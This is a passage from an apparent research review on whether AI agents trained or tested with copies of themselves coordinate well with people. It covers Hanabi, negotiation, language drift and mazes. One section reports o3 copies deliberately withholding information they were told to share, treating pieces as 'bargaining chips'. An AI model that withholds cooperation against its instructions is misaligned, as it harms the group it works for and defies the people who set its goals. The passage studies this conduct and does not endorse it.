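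Ratings add information because a team score combines both partners' work, so it can hold steady while the person does more of the work or loses interest. Ratings also need interpretation, because low mental effort isn't always a good sign. Some participants reported little mental effort with the Other-Play agent, but their comments showed that they had become frustrated and stopped trying to work with it. After it failed to act on several hints, one said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." That person still finishes the game in a trial, but might stop using the agent outside one, and the team score would not reflect that.

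A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), partly revised these findings. In it, 241 people each played Hanabi with two of eight agents. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between team score and teamwork rating was only 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The correlation between ratings and an agent's cross-play score with unrelated agents was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

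Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, so participants did not simply prefer hand-written agents to learned ones. Obvious mistakes seem to have affected the ratings. Participants could press a button to mark a move as questionable, and in 43% of the cases where they marked an agent's card play, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. The study had many participants, but its correlations with AI-only scores are based on at most seven agents, and a different selection of agents could change them.

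### Choosing a human baseline

An agent's score with a human partner is easier to interpret alongside the score a person would get in the agent's place. Carroll and colleagues found that, in some kitchens, people scored higher with the human-aware agent than pairs of people did. In Hanabi, the result of such a comparison can depend on which people take part.

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an agent called piKL3. They first trained a model to imitate the players in about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. Because such a model tends to play like an average person, they used search to create stronger versions that still resembled human play. They then trained an agent to cooperate with these versions and discouraged it from making moves that people rarely make. During live games, a further search helped the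 agent avoid serious mistakes. For comparison, they trained a simpler agent to score as highly as possible with the original imitation model as its partner.

The researchers recruited 56 testers with a wide range of experience. Each played one game with piKL3, one with the simpler agent and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Random usernames and delays before the agents' moves helped hide who was who. The average scores, under the strict rule, were:

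| Testers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Both agents did better than the human experts overall, but not conclusively. PiKL3 led by 2.64 points, and the standard errors of the two averages were 1.28 and 1.47. The pattern across skill levels is more informative. Experts did best with other experts, probably because many of them follow the same few sets of conventions, learned in online forums. Those conventions are much less useful with a beginner who doesn't know them.

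The overall result therefore depends on the mix of testers, a quarter of whom were experts. If the averages in the table are right, human experts would have beaten piKL3 overall if more than about 56% of the testers had been experts. An agent meant for the general public needs a different baseline from one meant for experts.

Practice together also matters. Bard and colleagues treat the performance of an established human team as the human version of self-play. Comparing such a team with an agent that has just met its partner would favor the humans. In a second experiment in 2022, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and averaged 22.23 points with piKL3, close to the 23.14 that experts scored with one another at a first meeting. Practice may explain why this average is higher than the 19.29 in the table, but these experts also knew that they were playing with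 an AI and earned money for each point.

A fair baseline for an agent's score with people puts a person in the agent's seat with the same partners, the same amount of practice and the same scoring rule. Averages from public websites don't meet this standard, because people there can choose their partners, and some pairs may have played together for years. The BoardGameArena games used for training averaged 15.88, and *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) cites an average of 17 for pairs on another site, Hanab.live. PiKL3's 17.18 is similar to these averages, but the comparison isn't a fair one.

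Comparisons between trials also require matched conditions. PiKL3's score of 17.18 is not directly comparable with the Other-Play bot's 15.75 from 2020, because the 2020 trial used the partial rule and a different group of people. Ratings need a human baseline too. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two agents, so each participant's ratings of the agents could be compared with their rating of a human partner.

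### Limits of these trials

Most of the samples were small. Halving the standard errors in the 2020 Hanabi trial would have required about 80 people instead of 20. Samples are small partly because trials take work to set up. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) note in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* that researchers often build the game interface and data collection system from scratch for each study, and they offer free tools to avoid this.

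A trial can have enough people but too few agents. The 2020 trial used one bot per training method, so an unusually good or bad training run could have affected the comparison. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reduced this risk in an Overcooked trial with 73 people by drawing each participant's partner at random from eight training runs of the method. But each person played only one 200-timestep game per method, half the length of Carroll and colleagues' games.

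Such short sessions mainly measure first impressions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 timesteps, or four minutes, partly to give adaptation more time to show. But someone might work with an assistant for weeks or months, which is long enough to learn to work around its odd habits or to get tired of doing so.

The games also leave out much of how people normally coordinate. Siu and colleagues point out that Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards. The 2022 trial disabled chat, and none of the agents in the trials from 2019 to 2022 could have explained a move or asked what a hint meant. An agent built on a current language model can do both, which might prevent some of the misunderstandings that lost these teams points. A game agent's transfer gap is therefore a poor estimate of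 a language model's.

These trials compared finished agents built in different ways. The results can show that one agent was a better partner than another, but not whether more self-play training would have raised or lowered a given agent's score with people.

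## Before-and-after trials: do gains from self-play training reach people?

To find out whether self-play training helps people, a researcher can test an agent with copies of itself and with people, train it by self-play, and then repeat both tests. Let S₀ and H₀ be the scores with copies and with people before training, and S₁ and H₁ the scores afterwards. The gain with copies is S₁ − S₀, and the gain with people is H₁ − H₀. If the gain with people is positive, at least some of the improvement has carried over.

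Whether gains carry over is a different question from whether the two final scores are equal. Training changes the transfer gap by

(S₁ − H₁) − (S₀ − H₀) = (S₁ − S₀) − (H₁ − H₀),

so the gap widens whenever scores rise more with copies than with people. Suppose an agent improves from 10 to 20 with copies and from 8 to 14 with people. Its transfer gap grows from 2 to 6, yet people are much better off with the trained version. A gap can also shrink without helping anyone, if training lowers the self-play score and leaves the human-partner score where it was.

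### GuessWhich

In an early trial of this kind, *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) trained two bots, a questioner and an answerer, to play an image-guessing game. The answerer sees a secret image. The questioner sees only a caption, asks about the image and then tries to pick it out of a large set. Both bots first learned to imitate human conversations about pictures. They then practiced together using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behavior to earn more reward. Each bot thus learned to suit a partner that was not a person, though this wasn't strictly self-play training because the bots were not copies of each other. After practice, the secret image moved from about 1,000th to about 500th place in the questioner's ranking of roughly 10,000 images.

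In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) had people play the questioner in a game called GuessWhich. Each person read the caption, asked nine questions and then clicked on images until they found the right one. Each played ten games with one version of the answerer, from either before or after the joint practice, for a total of 560 games. People needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the earlier version (95% margin of error 0.53) and 7.19 with the later one (0.55), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .44).

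This null result does not rule out a benefit. Combining the two margins gives a difference of 0.33 ± 0.76 attempts, so the joint practice might have saved people up to 0.43 attempts or added up to 1.09. A larger saving is unlikely, though the true range may be somewhat wider because ten games by one person are less informative than single games by ten people.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested the bots with each other on the same task. The table shows the average number of attempts, so lower is better.

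| Questioner | Answerer before joint practice | Answerer after joint practice |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Bot before joint practice | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Bot after joint practice | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The bots needed 0.9 fewer attempts when both had practised than when neither had. The human trial makes a reduction of that size unlikely for people. But nearly all of the bots' improvement came from the questioner. Replacing only the answerer with its practised version reduced attempts by 0.3 when the questioner had not practised, and made no difference when it had. The human trial was too small to rule out a reduction of 0.3.

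Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that progress between bots does not seem to predict progress with people. Their data support a narrower claim, because most of this team's gain came from the questioner bot, and people were paired with the answerer. A better test would pair the trained questioner with a human answerer, as the researchers suggest for future work.

### Language drift

Joint training can also change what words mean. When training rewards success at a task and nothing keeps the language human, a model's language can move away from human usage, which is called language drift.

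In an extreme case, the bots start with no human language. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, gave two bots a set of meaningless symbols. One bot, the answerer, saw an object with a shape, a color and a style, and the other had to learn two of these properties by asking it questions. There were 64 possible objects. When each bot had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as codes for whole objects. The bots were right about every object they had practised on, but about only 25.6% of new ones. They developed separate symbols for separate properties only after the researchers cut the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Accuracy on new objects then rose to 74.4%, but a person would still have had to learn what the symbols meant, for example that X meant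 "color".

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) started from human language instead. In its negotiation game, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and the full set is worth ten points to both. They discuss a split by chat, then separately record what they agreed. If the records conflict, both score zero.

The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then improved it by reinforcement learning with a second copy as its partner. When both copies kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers stopped updating the partner and mixed in more training on the human negotiations.

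The messages stayed readable, but the gain did not carry over to people. The model's average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the frozen copy but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, and the share of negotiations with people that ended in agreement dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues say that their trained agents outperformed the imitation model with people. For this agent, that is true only among completed deals, where the average rose from 6.2 to 6.4. That average leaves out failed negotiations, so it hides the training's main drawback, the drop in agreements.

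The problem was mostly the model's bargaining style. Its English was clear, but it tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked on the frozen copy, while people often preferred to leave with nothing. When the trained model also planned ahead by simulating the rest of each conversation, its score against the frozen copy reached 8.3, but its agreement rate with people fell to 57.2%.

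Drift also affects recent models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning models. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = the average over prompts *x* of D_KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people would, and it grows as the model becomes less likely to produce what people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on drift when the reward depends only on the final answer, because the text before the answer can then change freely. Training a model to imitate a fixed dataset does set a limit. They also found that separate training runs from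 the same starting model drifted in different ways, much as separate runs of a game agent settle on different conventions.

Their results concern the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which no partner has to understand. Messages to a partner are more constrained, because the partner has to act on them. But if the partner is a copy that changes along with the model, the two can both change how they communicate without losing any reward.

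### Deal or No Deal with a larger model

The main evidence that gains can reach people comes from Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, who returned to the same negotiation game with GPT-3.5. In their main experiments, the model saw the rules but no example negotiations. The training loop worked like this:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games, each with its own private values.
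2. Each game produces two records, one from each player's side, with that player's score.
3. The researchers keep the records with above-average scores.
4. They train the model further on those records, so that it imitates its own better games.
5. The new model plays the next 500 games, for up to ten rounds.

They ran the loop under three payoff rules. Each player's reward is X + λY, where X is the value of the player's own items and Y is the value of the partner's. With λ = 1 the game is cooperative, and both players receive the combined total. With λ = 0 it is semi-competitive, as in the original version, and players keep only their own points. With λ = −1 it is strictly competitive, and each player loses whatever the other gains.

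For the human tests, the researchers recruited about 60 screened crowd workers, paid them mainly for the points they scored, and collected 1,175 dialogues between people and models. They tested the model from every second round of training under the cooperative and semi-competitive rules, so each average comes from roughly 100 games or fewer.

In the cooperative game, the self-play score rose 11.4 points, from 0.7 to 12.1, and the score with people rose 7.0 points, from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6. The gain with people was about 60% of the self-play gain. In the semi-competitive game, the self-play score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 and the score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, so the gain with people was about three quarters of the self-play gain.

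The outcomes of individual games were very different, even though the cooperative averages were close, at 12.1 and 11.6. Liao and colleagues counted how many games ended in agreement and how many ended in an efficient deal, one in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

| Cooperative game | With copies | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before training | 6.8% | 32.7% |
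| Agreement after ten rounds | 91.0% | 64.0% |
| Efficient deal before training | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| Efficient deal after ten rounds | 89.6% | 38.0% |

After ten rounds, more than a third of the games with people ended without a deal. Deals were efficient about 98% of the time with copies and 59% of the time with people.

The peak of 11.6 and the percentages in the table come from different versions of the model. Scores with people peaked and began to decline before the tenth round, while the table covers the model after the tenth. Perfect play in the cooperative game averages 15 points, so a model that agrees with people in 64% of games would average at most about 9.6 even with perfect deals, if those games are typical. The tenth version therefore probably scored well below the peak. The peak may slightly overstate how well that version plays with people, because luck helps decide which of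 several tested versions scores highest.

Message length may explain some of the failed deals. In the cooperative game, the copies' conversations grew much longer over training, and the models often told each other exactly what every item was worth to them. People sometimes didn't read the long messages in full and then submitted proposals that didn't match. Liao and colleagues count this partly as human error but accept that the model's inefficient communication could also be a cause. A copy processes the whole message, so practice with copies does little to teach a model to be brief.

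The strictly competitive game produced a clearer case of a private convention, in which the model learned to submit the *other* player's share instead of its own. Suppose two players are dividing three books and agree that the model gets two. If the partner is a copy of the model, the model writes "1", the partner writes "2", and the numbers add up to three as the rules require. A human partner would write "1" for their own share, so the total would be two and the deal would fail. Copies reached agreement more often as training went on, but in preliminary tests with people about 95% of games ended without a deal.

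### When self-play understates an agent

Before training, GPT-3.5 scored 4.6 with people in the cooperative game and 0.7 with a copy of itself, a transfer gap of −3.9. A developer who screened models by self-play score would have rejected it as almost useless, even though people could already get some value from it.

The untrained model often sent invalid proposals or invented items that weren't in the game. When two copies played together, these errors compounded, and 22% of cooperative games stopped because a model had made five invalid attempts in a row. People could steer the model away from these errors, for example by telling it which items to propose. They had less reason to help under the semi-competitive rule, where the untrained model scored just 0.8 with people.

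A negative transfer gap may mean that much of a pair's success comes from the person. Suppose a task succeeds only if both players fill in a form correctly. The model does so half the time, independently of its partner, and a person always does. Two copies of the model then succeed 25% of the time, while the model and a person succeed 50% of the time, although the model is the same in both pairs. If the person also corrects the model's form, the score will be higher still.

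After training, the gap in best scores went from −3.9 to 0.5, even though people gained 7.0 points. Anyone who tracked only the gap would have missed this large benefit to people.

### Why the gains carried over

Liao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better rule-following, the explanation with the most support. Errors occurred in 56% of cooperative games before training and in under 1% afterwards. In the semi-competitive game, later versions of the model scored higher with people (correlation 0.29), but this relationship disappeared when the researchers excluded games without a deal (−0.04). When the model played with copies of itself, a correlation of 0.34 remained after the same exclusion. The model learned to complete more deals with both people and copies, but it learned to get better deals only with copies.

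This also helps reconcile the result with the 2017 trial. Lewis and colleagues started with an imitation model that already reached agreement with people in 76.5% of games, so it had little left to learn about the rules. In the same semi-competitive game, GPT-3.5 rose from 13.3% to 76.5% after ten rounds. The exact match is a coincidence, since the participants and their pay differed, but the similar rates suggest that much of what GPT-3.5 learned from self-play was what the earlier model had learned from human examples.

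Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 300 human negotiations without self-play. It scored 4.8 with people, almost the same as the 4.9 it reached through self-play alone. Adding two rounds of self-play to the training on human examples raised the score from 4.8 to 5.7.

Another of their explanations is that ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to its copies. The late decline in the cooperative game fits this idea, but performance with people can also drop sooner. In one semi-competitive experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on games played by GPT-4 before starting the self-play training loop. Between the second and third rounds, the score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, though some of this drop may be due to chance. The self-play score barely reflected the drop, falling only from 5.8 to 5.6.

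They also suggest that large language models resist drift because they have learned from text by many different people. This is plausible but untested, because the 2017 and 2024 experiments differed in training method as well as in model. Liao and colleagues tried two other models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but both scored too rarely in the first round to improve. Without training on the game, GPT-4 averaged 8.8 with a copy of itself in the cooperative version. Stronger models already know much of what GPT-3.5 had to learn, so today's models probably have less to gain from self-play training.

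### Self-play training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended self-play training to more open-ended conversation, often without human partners in the final test. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had Qwen-2.5-7B play every participant in a social situation, such as two neighbours arguing over garden space. The trained model beat its original version on measures such as empathy and compromise, but GPT-5 awarded the points during training and a version of it judged the final comparison. *IB-RL* (2026) trains both sides of a strategic dialogue and tests each with unfamiliar partners. This is a stronger check than testing the trained pair together, but the paper leaves evaluation with people to future work.

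People can also take part in a study without being the agent's partner. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026), human annotators read 100 persuasion dialogues and agreed with an automated judge on 91.2% of turns about whether the user's reply was rational. This agreement supports using the judge, but it doesn't measure how well the trained agent would persuade a real person.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) did test their model with human partners in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. In their game, a speaker describes one of four images and a listener picks it out. Each image comes up five times, so partners can develop shorthand. To train the speaker, they had Gemma-3-12B write four descriptions of each target while a listener model guessed from each one. Training then favored the shortest description that led to a correct guess. They trained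 only the speaker, so the two models couldn't change their use of language together.

In one experiment, 60 people acted as listeners, and the images were tangrams, which are abstract figures made of geometric pieces. Over the course of a game, the trained speaker's messages became 29% shorter and listeners' success rose by 27%. Some participants also played with the version of the speaker from before the simulated games, which makes this a before-and-after test. By the last repetition, they responded faster to the trained version (p = .001), though this may be partly because shorter messages take less time to read.

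The reward for brevity mattered, because a speaker trained only for success was more accurate with people but wrote much longer messages, and its accuracy did not improve during a game. Liao and colleagues' cooperative reward had no length penalty either, and their model's conversations also grew longer. A length penalty is a crude substitute for a human reader's limited patience, but it gave Gemma an incentive to be brief that it would not have got from practice with a listener that never tires of long messages.

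## Experiments pairing language models with copies and with other models

Trained Hanabi agents score about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves, so a new partner can hardly raise their scores. Most language models start much lower. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long collaborative tasks such as construction and trading, teams running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the 100 main tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These totals don't show whether a team failed because the model couldn't do the task even alone or because it could but failed when it had to share the work.

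### Mazes with a divided map

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separated these explanations with a maze that a model can solve either alone or with a partner. The paper appeared at the COLM conference in 2026, but its 32 models date from 2025 or earlier. Each maze is a six-by-six grid in which walls fill about 30% of the cells. The models worked in three settings:

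- alone, with the full map
- alone, with two maps that each hide about half the cells but together show the whole maze
- with a copy, where each holds one of the two maps and both must agree on every move

The second setting is the control. A model that does well there can combine two half-maps, so if it fails when paired with a copy of itself, the problem is in working together.

The copies could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the route from the transcript, and a program checked it under many possible coordinate systems so an unusual notation didn't count as a mistake. If the shortest route takes *a* steps and the pair ends *b* steps from the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75 without solving the maze.

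With the full map, half of the models solved nearly every maze. Dividing the map significantly lowered the scores of about a third of them, but almost all the models did reliably worse when a copy held the other half. GPT-4.1-mini, which can solve such mazes alone, solved 1% of them with a copy. GPT-4.1 solved 23%, o3 solved 66%, and GPT-5 solved 97%. GPT-5's few recorded failures came from the grading program. On larger mazes, the scores of the other strong models fell considerably, while GPT-5's barely changed.

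Two copies of the same language model did not always use the same notation. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first wrote coordinates as row and then column, and the second read them as column and then row. The mismatch was easy to miss because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way. Self-play training makes a Hanabi agent's conventions fit those of its copy, but general training on text does not guarantee this for language models. Two copies with different maps and different places in the conversation can settle on different conventions.

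Stronger models often prevented the problem with their first message. A copy of o3 opened by stating where its coordinates started, listing every cell on its map and asking about the hidden ones. GPT-4.1-mini described the symbols on its map and asked what its partner could see nearby. Across 53 pairings, those that did more of this groundwork scored higher (correlation 0.69), although more capable models also tend to do more of it.

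Davidson and colleagues then paired different models. The table shows average scores for four models that their developers offer for everyday use. Rows show the model that wrote the first message, and columns show its partner.

| First message from | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
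| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The four self-play scores on the diagonal average 0.67, and the twelve cross-play scores average 0.74, so these models did slightly better with other models than with copies of themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for the difference. Its copies sometimes kept asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on. At other times they split up to explore, which the grading program couldn't follow, so their score of 0.48 understates how well they did. Without Claude Sonnet 4, the averages are 0.74 with copies and 0.75 with other models, so S − X, in the notation of the theory section, is about zero.

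Some models scored lower with each other than with copies of themselves. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 with its copy and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with its own, but together they scored 0.28 or 0.32, depending on which started.

For many pairs, the score depended on which model wrote first. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. The second model tends to imitate the first. After a vague opening from GPT-4.1-mini, o3 no longer tried to establish the whole map and instead discussed one or two moves at a time.

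To test the effect of the opening, the researchers let o3 begin a conversation with a weaker model, then replaced o3 with a copy of that model. A single message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message couldn't have revealed the route, because o3 had seen only half of the map. Bringing in o3 after two weak models had talked for several turns helped less. People usually write the first message to an assistant, so an assistant's performance could similarly depend on how clearly its user begins, but the experiment had no human participants.

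### Ten copies that could help for free

In the maze, neither partner can reach the goal without the other, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied a setting in which an agent neither gains nor loses anything by helping. Ten copies of a model each start with different pieces of information from a set of 100. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task requires four pieces. Agents can look up who holds a piece, ask for it, and send pieces to others while keeping them. Messages are free. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

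The best strategy is simply to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. A program that did this finished an average of 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 79% as many, but o3 reached only 17% and GPT-4.1-mini only 6%.

A low total could mean that the agents were unwilling to share or that they couldn't carry out the steps. Yadav and colleagues separated these two causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In the first version, a program sent all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, so a low score pointed to a problem with sharing. In the second, a program answered every request truthfully, so a low score meant that the agents failed to ask for the right pieces or to submit finished tasks. The table gives each result as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks.

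| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Copies of o3 did almost everything right when a program handled the sharing, but they got very little done when they had to do the sharing themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed nearly the opposite pattern. It shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting. GPT-4.1-mini struggled with both.

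Two findings suggest that o3 withheld information on purpose. In 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting, it reasoned explicitly about withholding pieces or using them as leverage, and one note called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned this way. When the researchers gave agents a bonus for each piece they sent, worth a tenth of a completed task, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to about 100. A bonus would do little for an agent that didn't know how to share. Spelling out the best strategy in the instructions also raised o3's output, by 83%, so the vagueness of the general instruction to cooperate may have been part of the problem.

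The result for o3-mini is less clear. In normal play, it answered about 95% of requests and reached 50% of the maximum, but it reached only 17% when a program sent the requests. If it were simply unwilling to share, it should have refused in normal play too. Automation may have changed its behavior, perhaps because it received many more requests, so the 17% is not a reliable measure of how willing o3-mini normally is to share.

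o3's result here contrasts sharply with its result in the maze, where it scored 0.88 with a copy. A self-play score therefore applies only to a model on a particular task with particular instructions, and a model that works well with its copies on one task may hardly help them on another. Since all ten agents were copies, the experiment doesn't show whether o3 would have been more generous to a different model or to a person.

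### Hanabi in mixed teams

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in Hanabi, so the results can be roughly compared with those of the trained agents in earlier sections. Each model played with copies of itself in teams of two to five, with ten games at each team size. A minimal prompt described the current state of the game. A richer one added strategy advice and a list of what each hidden card could still be, computed by the game software. With a third prompt, the models had to work out these lists themselves and carry their notes from turn to turn.

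The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, depending on the prompt and the number of players. Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 in three-player games with the richer prompt. Models that don't reason at length before answering stayed below 10. When the models had to keep their own notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with the richer prompt, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 lower. All these scores use the partial rule, so the strict rule would lower at least some of them.

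Ramesh and colleagues chose two models with clearly different self-play scores for their mixed teams. When the models kept their own notes, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Every mixed team had one Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini. The mixed teams' average score fell between these two.

By contrast, the trained SAD agents of 2020 lost nearly all their points when paired with separately trained partners that were just as skilled. If Grok-3-mini and o4-mini had relied on private codes to the same degree, their mixed teams would have scored below teams of either model alone. An intermediate score is to be expected if each model plays at its own level of skill and can read the other's hints about as well as its own.

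Both models probably learned from the large amount people have written about Hanabi, which is a plausible explanation for the result. But the models also had less to lose from changing partners, because a team that scores 13 depends on reading far less into each hint than a team that scores 24. The evidence is also thin, because the experiment used a single pair of models, always with one copy of the stronger one. Both models also received the same instructions and kept notes in the same format, which might not be true of models from independent developers.

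### Coordinating without a conversation

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that its partner was running the same model and showed it a table of payoffs. Both copies then chose at the same time, with no earlier rounds and no messages, whereas partners in the maze can ask each other what a coordinate means. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint result to +1 for the best. Zero is the joint payoff at the game's worst symmetric equilibrium (an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy).

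Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best joint result in four and scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Smaller models with downloadable weights did much worse when the players had to choose different actions. Several, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in those games but above zero in games that reward matching. Copies tend to reason alike, which helps them match but makes it harder for them to take different roles.

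In games between teams of two or three copies with three actions each, most of the smaller models scored below zero in almost every kind of game. The researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of these games because of the cost.

A model that assumes its partner will do whatever it does can be wrong when that partner is not a copy of itself. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob must guess which it is. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair is certain to end up with 5 points. Either player can also end the game for a reward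 of one point or less.

If the partners share a code, using the light earns 10 points. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, guessing earns zero on average, so it is better to remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, which worked with its copy. But GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog and treated that as the natural reading. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 points. As in the lever game, a choice that worked very well with a copy worked poorly with an unfamiliar partner.

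Most models had no code that worked, even with copies of themselves. As Alice, GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information. It acted as though the copies had an obvious code, but they did not. By contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in matching games, perhaps because players in those games only have to choose the same action. In Cat & Dog, Alice has to use the light consistently, and a copy in a different role has to guess how Alice is using it.

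Newer models are not reliably better at this. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. Adding a short instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions had a clearer effect, and the models then consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. That choice should work with a person too, since anyone can see the animal once the wall is gone. The same instruction backfired in a version with repeated rounds, because the models kept taking the safe option when they could have earned more by building up a code with their partners.

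### Recurring mistakes between copies

Totals show how often copies fail, but improving an agent requires knowing what goes wrong. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, recorded 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, a much older model than those in Cat & Dog. The copies had different information or different tools and worked on four kinds of puzzle, with 100 conversations for each:

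- In the first, one copy described abstract figures so that the other could put them in order. The pairs succeeded 34% of the time.
- In the second, one copy could see a map and directed the other through it (55%).
- In the third, they filled in a grid together, but one could place only crosses and the other only circles (73%).
- In the fourth, they looked for differences between two pictures (80%).

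GPT-4o then read the transcripts and listed 1,621 mistakes, which Hernandez and Wilson sorted into six groups by similarity. The copies misread images, reasoned poorly about space, lost track of what they had tried, ignored feedback, failed to check their progress and described things vaguely. Ignoring feedback was most closely tied to failure, occurring in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. In one case, a copy submitted a sequence of figures, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence and submitted the first one again. Because GPT-4o also identified the mistakes, it may have missed some that it tends to make itself.

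Copies may be particularly bad at correcting each other. In one grid puzzle, the checking tool reported a remaining difference, and both copies decided the tool was broken. In the mazes, Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models. Agreement saves time when both partners are right, but when one has misunderstood something, a partner who objects is more useful than one who shares the misunderstanding, and a person might well object.

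Hernandez and Wilson added six instructions to the prompt, one for each group of mistakes. For example, they instructed the model never to resubmit a rejected answer. In 200 new conversations, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 70.5% (p = .019). The instructions were meant to repair communication between copies, but most of them would make sense with any partner. It is unknown whether they would help GPT-4o work with people.

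### What pairing models can test

Comparing self-play with cross-play tests whether an agent's success depends on having an identical partner. Gemini 3 Pro's success in Cat & Dog depended on having one, while the success of the four everyday models in the maze generally did not.

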